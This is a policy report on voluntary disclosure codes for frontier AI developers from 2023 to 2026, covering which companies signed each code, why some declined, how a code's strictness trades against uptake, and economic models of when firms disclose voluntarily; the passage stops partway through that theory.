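# Voluntary disclosure codes for frontier AI developers: who signs, why, and how the codes lose force

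## What a voluntary disclosure code is, and the main ones since 2023

A voluntary disclosure code for artificial intelligence (AI) is a public text that companies may choose to sign. By signing, a company agrees to publish information about its AI models and how it manages their risks, or to report that information to another body. The White House under President Joe Biden announced the first major code in July 2023. By December 2026, five more texts of comparable prominence had followed, from the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies, the British and South Korean governments jointly, the European Union, the White House under President Donald Trump, and King Charles III together with a British charity.

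Governments have practical reasons to try a code before a statute. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that companies can experiment with different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment, and that one text can serve countries with different legal systems. They also note that a code can fail if a company stays out, claims to take part but does nothing, carries out only some of the text, or carries it out in a way no outsider can check. How easy each of these is depends a good deal on the code's design.

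### Basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, officially defines the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes some narrow systems that could cause similar harm. The models that meet this definition change over time, and a model at the frontier in November 2023 was well behind it three years later. Anyone who drafts a code has to decide how to handle this change, and the choice affects which models a promise covers.

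When a frontier developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card. The card reports what the model can do, where it fails and what safety tests the company ran, such as tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network.

A company writes a safety framework in advance to cover its conduct across models. In October 2023 the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described such a document under the name "responsible capability scaling" in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The document should state which risks the company will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work until better safeguards exist. Readers can compare a system card with the framework and ask whether the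 company ran the tests it had promised and acted on the results.

Third-party verification is a check, by someone outside the company, that what the company disclosed or promised is true. An evaluation tests the model itself, for example by having outside specialists try to trick it into writing malicious software. An audit checks whether the company's controls and statements are as it describes them. A company can pass an audit and still have built a dangerous model, and a model can do well in an evaluation even if the company guards it poorly against theft. In the same 2023 release, the British department recommended a form of evaluation, in which developers employ third parties to try to hack their systems.

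### The parts of a code

A complete code has an organization that convenes it, a written text, signatories, a channel for reporting, someone who checks compliance, and a consequence for breach. Most codes since 2023 lack at least two of these.

The convener is the government or other body that drafts the text, invites companies to sign and announces the result. Some conveners can pass a law if companies don't meet their expectations, while others can offer companies only prestige.

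A code's text specifies what signatories promise, for which models and for how long. Wang and colleagues argue that each commitment should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. If a commitment doesn't specify that evidence, a company and its critics can agree on what the company did but disagree about whether it kept its word, and neither side will be clearly wrong.

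Signatories are the companies that have publicly accepted all or part of a code. Uptake means how many of the companies a code is aimed at have signed it, and how much of it they accepted.

The reporting channel is how a company's disclosures reach their audience, which may be the public, a government office, other companies or only the company's own board. A confidential report may give a regulator more detail than any company would publish, but customers, researchers and journalists gain nothing from it directly.

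A checker compares what companies report with what they do. A company that breaches the code may face a fine, removal from a list or bad publicity. Bad publicity can follow even if the code doesn't mention it, but only if someone notices the breach, so it depends on the reporting channel and the checker.

| Code | Convener | Companies that join | Text | What companies publish or report, and to whom | Checker and consequence |
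|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | US government under Biden | Leading AI companies, in three rounds | Eight commitments on safety, security and public trust | Public reports on new models, under one commitment of the eight; some sharing with governments and other companies | No checker; no penalty |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023, with the OECD reporting framework, February 2025 | G7 leaders; the OECD runs the reporting | Any organisation that develops advanced AI systems | 11 actions, and a questionnaire of 39 questions | Public reports on new models; answers to the questionnaire, which the OECD posts online | No check on the truth of the answers; no penalty |
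| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Frontier developers and other large AI companies | Commitments on assessing risk, setting thresholds, accountability and transparency | A safety framework, to the public; further detail to trusted bodies such as home governments | No checker; no penalty |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, July 2025 | European Commission, with independent experts as drafters | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Three chapters: transparency, copyright, safety and security | Mainly reports to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the model; summaries to the public in some cases | AI Office; penalties under the AI Act |
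| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | US government under Trump | Six large technology companies | One page with four layers of control | Nothing to the public; reports to a committee of the company's own board | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company chooses; no penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | King Charles III and the Ditchley Foundation | No published list of signatories; companies took part in the drafting | Ten principles | Nothing | No checker; no penalty |

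### Codes with a promise to publish

The White House commitments of 2023 cover a lot of ground. Companies agreed to:

- "red-team" their models, which means having people attack a model to find its faults
- share information about risks with governments and with each other
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
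- develop ways of marking AI-generated content
- report publicly on their models
- research the risks to society
- put AI to work on large social problems such as disease and climate change

As Wang and colleagues note, only the sixth of these commitments, on public reporting, required companies to make anything public. They break it into seven items, which are roughly what a good system card contains: the model's capabilities, its limitations, suitable uses, unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, risks to society, and the adversarial testing the company relied on when it judged the model fit for release. A company could keep the other seven commitments without publishing anything. There are good reasons to withhold some of this information, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them.

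The July 2023 White House commitments applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the examples of models a new one had to surpass. Read literally, the commitments did not cover a model that merely caught up with those of a company's rivals. When a second group of companies joined in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The commitments then covered any new model that surpassed its developer's previous best, even if it trailed rivals' models. Neither version covered a new model that was weaker than its developer's best, even if millions of people were going to use it.

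Companies also kept wide discretion over what counted as compliance. Under the seventh commitment they promised to empower their trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, and probably any large technology company could claim to be doing all four already. The text offered no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the signatories. They add that some commitments fitted some signatories badly. For example, companies that mostly do not develop models promised to protect model weights. Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the results. From the start, the companies described the commitments as temporary, saying they intended to keep to them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

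The G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023. It came out of the Hiroshima process, a round of talks that Japan had started during its G7 presidency. With the code, the leaders issued 11 guiding principles, which the law firm Hogan Lovells (2023) describes as a blueprint for developers, deployers and users of AI. The code asks developers of advanced systems to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate and inappropriate uses, in terms very close to those of the sixth White House commitment.

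The G7 code had no reporting channel of its own for more than a year. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that gathers comparable statistics and policy data, supplied one in February 2025. Companies that choose to take part answer 39 questions on matters such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD posts the answers on a public website. The shared questions make it easier to compare companies, but each company decides how much detail to give, and the OECD does not verify the answers.

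The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, centre on the safety framework. The idea had a trial run. Before the Bletchley summit of 2023 the British technology secretary asked leading developers to set out their safety policies, and, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported, several of them did so within about a month. At Seoul a request became a written promise with a date: signatories undertook to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. In it they would:

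- explain how they assess severe risks over the life of a model
- name the thresholds at which such a risk would become intolerable
- say what they would do to stay below those thresholds

They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below the line.

This promise is more demanding than the White House one and easier to check, since anyone can see whether a framework exists on the due date. But the companies still decide most of what the frameworks contain. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments where it thinks that appropriate. Each may also withhold details if it judges that publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. Signatories said they would share more with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate".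 A reader can therefore confirm that a company published a framework and still have little idea whether its thresholds are strict.

### The EU code and the law behind it

Unlike the other five codes, the European Union's is backed by a binding law. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for meeting those duties. Independent experts prepared the code in consultation with companies and other interested parties, and it was published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover duties in Article 53 of the Act, which apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter covers duties in Article 55, which apply only to the few companies whose models are advanced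 enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

A company that refuses to sign must still meet all of the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it complies. According to the Commission, companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must demonstrate "via alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. By contrast, if a company had accepted only half of the 2023 White House commitments, the other half would not have applied to it.

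The drafters of the code with the most legal force designed it mainly to inform a regulator rather than the public. Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard Model Documentation Form and keeps it ready for the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising such models, and for firms that build products on the model. The drafters only encourage signatories to consider publishing any of it, though the Act separately obliges every provider to publish a summary of the content it used to train its model. Under the safety and security chapter, a signatory sends the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model in scope. It publishes summarised versions only so far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove whatever would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

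Signatories to the EU code also have discretion, because they write their own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable. But they have to justify those criteria to an office that can ask further questions, and the Commission can impose fines. A good system card under the old White House commitments may well be more useful than the EU code to an outside researcher who wants to compare two models. The EU arrangement still looks considerably stronger than anything else in the table for finding out whether a company is telling the truth.

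### Texts with little or nothing to publish

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that an executive order of the same date directs the US government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* accurately describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, a list that does not include disclosure.

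Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the wording. Each company agrees to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the danger that a model breaks into computer systems on its own. An internal team confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any faults, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

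Under the Accord, reports go no further than the company's own board. The National Law Review lists what the signatories left undecided: who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test, what they should report, and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. No federal agency supervises compliance, and the text contains no penalties. The companies wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but without a duty to publish, the public would have to rely on each company's account of what its auditor found.

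By a strict definition, the Accord is hardly a disclosure code. It calls for disclosure only to an outside auditor and to directors, though that is more than companies owed under most of the earlier texts. Its requirements could still expand. The signatories acknowledged that legislators might eventually turn the four layers into law, and LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that a White House task force has since set the first deadlines for putting them in place. The G7 code similarly gained its questionnaire well after the text appeared.

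The Dumfries House Principles are even further from being a disclosure code. King Charles gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity concerned with transatlantic relations, then facilitated confidential discussions and published the principles on 4 December, according to its own account, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, names Google DeepMind, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies that helped draw them up.

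*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, lists all ten of the principles' headings, which range from "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" to the benefits of AI for education. Some of the text under the headings is more pointed. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a line that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), the principles also reserve decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care for humans, and call for international agreement on red lines for matters such as biological weapons and AI that copies itself.

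None of this calls for a company to write a document. The seventh heading, that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", comes closest to a disclosure clause, but it describes a quality of AI systems. Freedom Bunker reports that the principles have no reporting requirement or enforcement. This fits the Ditchley Foundation's statement that their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". It also fits the King's remark, reported in LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, that the principles were never meant as the final word.

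It is unclear whether the principles have signatories. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but adds that it is unclear how binding the text is. LBC reports that technology firms "agreed" the principles. Freedom Bunker states that no company formally signed, and that royal sources cited the companies' part in the drafting and their attendance at the launch as signs of support. Freedom Bunker is a weak source on its own, but the Ditchley Foundation's announcement names only "participants", and as the publisher it would have had every reason to advertise any signatures. The announcement also quotes George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcoming the principles. On this evidence, several frontier developers helped write the text and at least one publicly endorsed it, neither of which amounts to signing.

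## Which companies sign, which decline, and how the text affects the count

It is unclear whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles, but the participants in the other five codes are public. The number of participants ranges from six companies for the White House Accord to 35 for the latest round of OECD reports. This number is a poor guide to how well a code covers frontier developers. The OECD's list includes a South Korean preparatory school and RATP, the company that runs the Paris metro, but not Meta or xAI.

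### The count for each code

Seven companies joined the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The first group included most of the American companies then developing frontier models. The second was more mixed, and included Palantir and Salesforce, which mainly sell software to other organisations, and Scale AI, which was best known for preparing training data. xAI, which Musk had announced days before the first signing, never joined.

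Another 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* names 13 of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and Zhipu, a Chinese developer. The other three were Inflection and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. No companies from China, South Korea or the Gulf had signed an earlier code.

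Companies take part in the G7 code by answering the OECD's questionnaire, so the number of published reports is the best measure of uptake. At the launch in February 2025, 13 companies promised to answer, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the first 19 organisations to file, including 12 of those 13. Amazon, the thirteenth, filed at the end of October.

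According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the OECD had published those 19 reports by early May 2025 and 24 by late November. (HAIP stands for the Hiroshima AI Process.) Infosys, an Indian IT services company, brought the 2025 total to 25 in December. For 2026, the OECD's table showed 35 reports by 30 November, 16 from organisations that had also reported in 2025 and 19 from newcomers. Cohere is the only newcomer well known for training large general-purpose models.

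Organisations that helped design the questionnaire often did not answer it. Seventeen sat on the task force that informed the design, and Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them had filed a report.

According to the European Commission, 21 companies had signed the whole EU code by 9 September 2026, and xAI had signed one chapter. The full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of the others are much smaller, and many are European.

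The European Commission's list of full signatories shrank by a quarter between 17 April and 1 August, from 28 to 21, but no leading developer left. Eight names disappeared, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and one new name, AI Studio Delta, appeared. The Commission gave no reason for the change. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission also lets "potential future" providers sign, so some of the eight may never have had a model that the code covered.

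Six companies signed the White House Accord of September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. CNA (2026) reports that when officials met the signatories on 3 December, the White House listed the same group but named SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI.

### Coverage of the leading developers

A better measure of uptake is how many of the developers with the most capable models have signed a code. The table covers the main American developers, Nvidia, Europe's Mistral AI and three prominent Chinese companies.

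| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | OECD reports | EU code | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | At launch | 2025 and 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | At launch | 2025 and 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Google | July 2023 | At launch | 2025 and 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | July 2023 | At launch | None | Declined | Signed |
| xAI | No | At launch | None | One chapter of three | Signed |
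| Microsoft | July 2023 | At launch | 2025 and 2026 | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Amazon | July 2023 | At launch | 2025 | Signed | Attended, did not sign |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Later | None | No | Signed |
| Mistral AI | No | At launch | Pledged, not filed | Signed | No |
| Zhipu | No | At launch | None | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | None | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | None | No | No |

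The first five rows are the Accord's signatories except Nvidia, which is chiefly a chip maker. The Seoul commitments and the Accord cover all five developers, and the 2023 White House commitments cover four. The EU code covers three in full and one in part, and the OECD reports cover three. The OECD reports therefore have the weakest coverage of these developers despite having the most participants, while the Accord, which has the fewest participants, ties with the Seoul commitments for the strongest.

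Adding the three Chinese developers lowers the share of companies that each code covers. Seoul then covers six of eight, the Accord five, the White House commitments four, and the EU code and the OECD reports three each. A different choice of companies would change these fractions somewhat, but it's hard to think of a reasonable choice that would put the OECD reports first.

Another weakness of counting the EU code's signatories is that a company whose models pose no systemic risk can sign the whole code and take on few extra duties, yet count as much toward the total as Google.

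OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined every code in the table. Meta and xAI signed at Seoul and signed the Accord, but neither has filed with the OECD or accepted the EU code in full. The work involved probably can't explain this alone, since a safety framework of the kind promised at Seoul arguably takes more work than the OECD's questionnaire.

### Reasons for declining or signing in part

Meta gave its reasons for rejecting the EU code on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published. Kroet (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties for model developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He added that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". If Kaplan was right about the code's scope, Meta had a clear reason not to sign, because a company that doesn't sign has to do only what the Act requires. But Meta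 can't have objected to voluntary codes as such, since it had already signed two and signed the Accord 14 months later.

xAI announced at the end of the same month that it would sign the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright provisions over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The disputed material was thus about documentation and copyright, and the rules on severe risk were apparently tolerable.

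Companies with such complaints sometimes sign anyway. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed the whole EU code while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Google and Meta both disliked the law behind the code, and an observer couldn't have predicted from their public statements alone which of them would sign.

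Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list, and this report has found no public explanation from any of them. They are also missing from the OECD's table, apparently because they are not eligible to file. An organisation can file only if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body), or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China appears to meet none of these conditions. Bogen and colleagues point out that the rule also excludes companies from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates, where two of the Seoul signatories are based. A Chinese or Emirati developer's absence from the OECD's table therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it declined to file.

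Meta and xAI are American and could file at any time, but neither seems to have said publicly why it hasn't. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people in AI and found that about half had heard of the questionnaire but didn't know it in detail. They also heard that small companies lacked the staff to fill it in, and that some specialised firms thought it was meant for developers of large models. These obstacles hardly apply to Meta.

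Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and executives of the chip maker AMD and of Palantir were guests at the White House but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The article gives no reason for any of them, and it is unclear whether the White House asked them to sign. Microsoft and Amazon had joined every earlier code in the table, so a general dislike of commitments is unlikely to be their reason.

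### How conveners obtain signatures

The most direct way to get companies to sign is an invitation from a head of government. President Biden received executives of the first seven companies at the White House in July 2023, and President Trump unveiled the Accord at a meeting with technology executives in September 2026. The British and South Korean governments had 16 companies ready to announce on the first day of the Seoul summit, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the agreement a world first. An executive who accepts gets publicity and some goodwill from a government that may later regulate the company or buy from it.

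This method makes the count hard to interpret. A convener can choose companies that are likely to agree, settle the matter privately and announce only the acceptances. A list of 16 signatories could come from 16 invitations or from 40. For the Accord, reporters could at least see which companies were present and didn't sign.

The European Commission set no deadline for signing the EU code, but it asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025. CADE's *AI office opens signature process for General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to list signatories publicly from that day. A company that had not signed by then would be absent from a list that journalists were waiting to read. The Act's duties for providers began on 2 August. Google and xAI announced their decisions in the last two days of July. The Commission also told companies that non-signatories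 might face more requests for information. When the list came out, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). The accusation was exaggerated, since Meta declined and still offers its services in Europe, but companies were under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests.

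A shared announcement works less well when a company can promise now and do the work later. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of its questionnaire in Paris, and more than 50 organisations, including Amazon and Mistral AI, pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). By 30 November only about 20 of them had a report in the OECD's table, and Amazon and Mistral were not among them. The others may still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time, though it had encouraged them to do so by 1 September to be included in its next analysis. The smaller group that pledged in February 2025 did much better, with 12 of its 13 members reporting in the first batch.

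Which country convenes a code also seems to affect who takes part. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and Japanese organisations submitted nine of the first 24 reports. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the relaunch took place in Paris. The new questionnaire was also simpler, which must have helped, but it was available in every eligible country and the increase was mainly French. The French organisers probably persuaded companies they already knew.

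Companies can also bargain over the wording before they sign. The EU code was due in May 2025 but appeared in July. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that technology businesses were meanwhile pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, but the Commission refused.

A separate EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, is a clearer case of a text that became milder. According to the National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* (2026), the drafters made optional several measures that had been mandatory in the first draft of December 2025, including disclosure of where content came from and forensic methods of detecting AI output. The final text also allows a single layer of marking in some settings where the draft had required several. These changes should not all be attributed to lobbying, because the final text acknowledges that forensic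 detection is not yet mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements, and a convener gains little by having companies sign up to a duty that nobody can carry out.

Finally, a convener can let companies sign only part of a code. The Commission confirmed on 17 July 2025 that companies could sign the EU code chapter by chapter (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI model providers told they can opt out*), although a company loses the code's help with compliance for whatever it leaves out. Two weeks later xAI signed only the part that deals with the worst risks. It called terms elsewhere in the code over-reach, and its statement suggests that it would have stayed out, as Meta did, if the Commission had insisted on all three chapters. If so, the option to sign separate chapters brought in a frontier developer that would otherwise have declined.

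The option to sign individual chapters also makes the number of signatories harder to interpret. Bertuzzi's summary of the first list includes xAI among the companies that "signed on", beside OpenAI and Anthropic, although xAI had accepted one chapter and they had accepted three. If many companies signed selectively, each would tend to drop the chapter it found most inconvenient. So far only xAI has done this, probably because the AI Act's duties still apply to anyone who opts out.

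### Breadth against strictness

A stricter text requires more of each signatory and usually attracts fewer of them. Suppose, for example, that ten developers differ in how much effort they will accept. The least willing accepts at most 1 unit, the next at most 2, and so on up to 10. If a code requires *k* units from each signatory, every developer whose limit is *k* or higher signs. That gives 11 − *k* signatories and a total effort of *k*(11 − *k*).

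If a code requires 1 unit of effort from each signatory (*k* = 1), all ten companies sign, for a total of 10 units. If it requires 10 units, only one company signs, and the total is again 10. The total peaks at 30 units, when *k* is 5 and six companies sign, or when *k* is 6 and five sign.

Total effort peaks at a middle level of strictness because each increase both adds and removes effort. If the convener raises the required effort from *k* to *k* + 1 units, one company leaves, which removes *k* units, and each of the 10 − *k* companies that stay does one unit more. The net change is 10 − 2*k*, which is positive while *k* is below 5, zero at 5 and negative after that.

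But total effort can be a misleading target, because it includes what companies would have done anyway. If the signatories already do everything in the text, the code adds nothing, however many sign. Most real codes add some effort, but less than the total. Suppose each developer already does half of what it would be willing to do, so the one with a limit of 10 does 5 units without any code. A signatory then adds *k* minus what it did before, or nothing if it already did more than *k*.

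| Cost of the code (*k*) | Signatories | Total effort | Effort added, if each developer already does half its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 28 | 11 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 |

The best code is now stricter, with a cost of 7, and has fewer signatories, at four. A convener that wanted as many signatories as possible would choose a cost of 1, and all ten companies would sign, but the code would change almost nothing.

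Some of the real codes asked signatories for things they were already doing. Several developers had published safety policies for the Bletchley summit, half a year before they promised at Seoul to publish frameworks, so the Seoul commitments probably added more at companies that had no such policy. Business Standard notes that AI developers already test their own models and publish safety assessments, which overlaps a good deal with the Accord's first layer of internal controls. The Accord's demands for an outside auditor and an independent board committee are likely to add more. Because of the overlap, the Accord's full coverage of the leading American developers is weaker evidence of success than it looks.

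A convener can also ease the trade-off by offering signatories something in return. If the code in the example gives each signatory a benefit worth 2, a developer with a limit of 4 will accept a code that requires 6 units of effort. Seven companies then sign at that level instead of five, and total effort rises from 30 to 42. The EU is in roughly this position. Its code is the most demanding of the five, yet more of the companies in the developer table have signed it in full than have signed the Accord (six against five without Nvidia), because signing makes it easier to comply with a law that applies whether or not they sign.

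Most of the evidence on whether looser texts attract more companies comes from the OECD's questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues conclude that its open questions and lack of a fixed format let very different organisations take part. Of the first 24 participants, 18 were large enterprises, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten employees. They warn that asking for too much detail could discourage companies, especially small ones. But they had data on only one version of the form, so they couldn't observe how a stricter one would have affected participation.

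They also found that a loose text can put companies off. Some organisations spent time working out whether to describe one model or the whole company. More importantly, a company with strong safety practices gains little from reporting if readers can't tell its report from a weaker company's. A stricter form with comparable answers could therefore attract developers with strong safety practices and deter those with something to hide. The example leaves out this effect because it assumes each company's limit stays the same whatever the text.

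It also treats all ten developers as equally important, which is probably its most serious flaw for frontier AI. A convener can tighten the text and lose little if the least willing developer builds weak models. But if that developer is Meta, whose models many other companies build on, its absence may matter more than that of the eight small signatories that disappeared from the EU's list in 2026.

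## When a company gains by disclosing

A company gains by publishing a fact about itself if outsiders would otherwise assume something worse. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, this incentive is strong enough to make almost every company disclose, even without pressure from a law or code. Economists call this result unraveling. Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions, and each unmet condition gives developers a different reason not to disclose.

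### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. He may say nothing, or something vague, but he can't lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He foresees this, so he does best to state the true number.

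To apply this to AI, suppose each developer has a safety quality score from 0 to 100, which is how a fully informed outsider would rate its models and practices. Every score is equally likely. Each developer knows its own score, can publish it for free, and wants outsiders to rate it as highly as possible.

If nobody published, outsiders would assume every developer had the average score, 50. Any developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those developers publish, the rest average 25, so the developers between 25 and 50 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a developer with a score of zero has no reason to publish. A developer with a score of 10 publishes this embarrassing number because outsiders would otherwise assume a worse one.

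The argument does not depend on competition. Grossman assumed a monopolist selling to strangers who would never buy again, because such a seller has the most to gain by misleading people, and the result still held. So the small number of frontier developers does not undermine the argument.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can report or withhold each of several pieces of data. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any data the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom acknowledged that this demands a lot of the buyer, who must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

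The argument holds only if outsiders know that the information exists and think worse of a company that withholds it, and if the company publishes truthfully and at no cost. Grossman concluded that governments have no reason to make disclosure compulsory when these conditions are met. He added that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and he advised "extreme caution" about the policy conclusion.

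### When publishing is costly

In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, a company that publishes incurs a fixed cost *c*, for example because rivals can use the information. Suppose *c* is measured in safety-score points, so that a cost of 10 cancels the benefit of looking 10 points better.

Developers with scores below some threshold *t* now stay silent. Their scores lie evenly between 0 and *t*, so outsiders rate them at *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gets *t* − *c* if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't, and these must be equal:

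*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

With a cost of 10, developers scoring below 20 stay silent and outsiders rate them all at 10. A developer with a score of 18 is underrated, but publishing would leave it with 8, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent. With a cost of 25, half of all developers stay silent. With a cost of 50, even a developer with a perfect score gains nothing by publishing, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

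The harm from disclosure has this effect only if it falls on good and bad developers alike. If a developer hides a failed test because customers would leave, sceptical outsiders will guess that it is hiding bad news. But a developer that doesn't describe how it guards its model weights may have excellent security, because the description would help a thief whether its security is good or bad.

The threshold depends on the reward for a good reputation as much as on the cost. If each extra point is worth only *b* units to a developer, the threshold becomes 2*c*/*b*. At a cost of 10, developers below 40 stay silent when *b* is 0.5, and nobody gains by publishing when *b* is 0.2.

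For the gravest risks, *b* may well be low among a developer's customers. A business that buys access to a model cares whether the model leaks its data, but if the model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the harm falls on other people. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff describe a similar pattern for food in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, where compulsory labels usually fill gaps in consumers' knowledge better than they deal with harm to third parties. Pressure from customers alone is therefore likely to make developers disclose more about a model's reliability than about how it could contribute to a catastrophe.

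### When there may be no results

A company that discloses nothing may have nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the better-known theory, managers can withhold information because outsiders can't tell whether they have it.

In the safety example, suppose that a developer has test results with probability *p*. Publishing them is free, but a developer without results can't prove that it has none. The silent group then contains untested developers, who average 50, and tested developers with scores below *t*, who average *t*/2. Outsiders rate a silent developer at the weighted average of the two:

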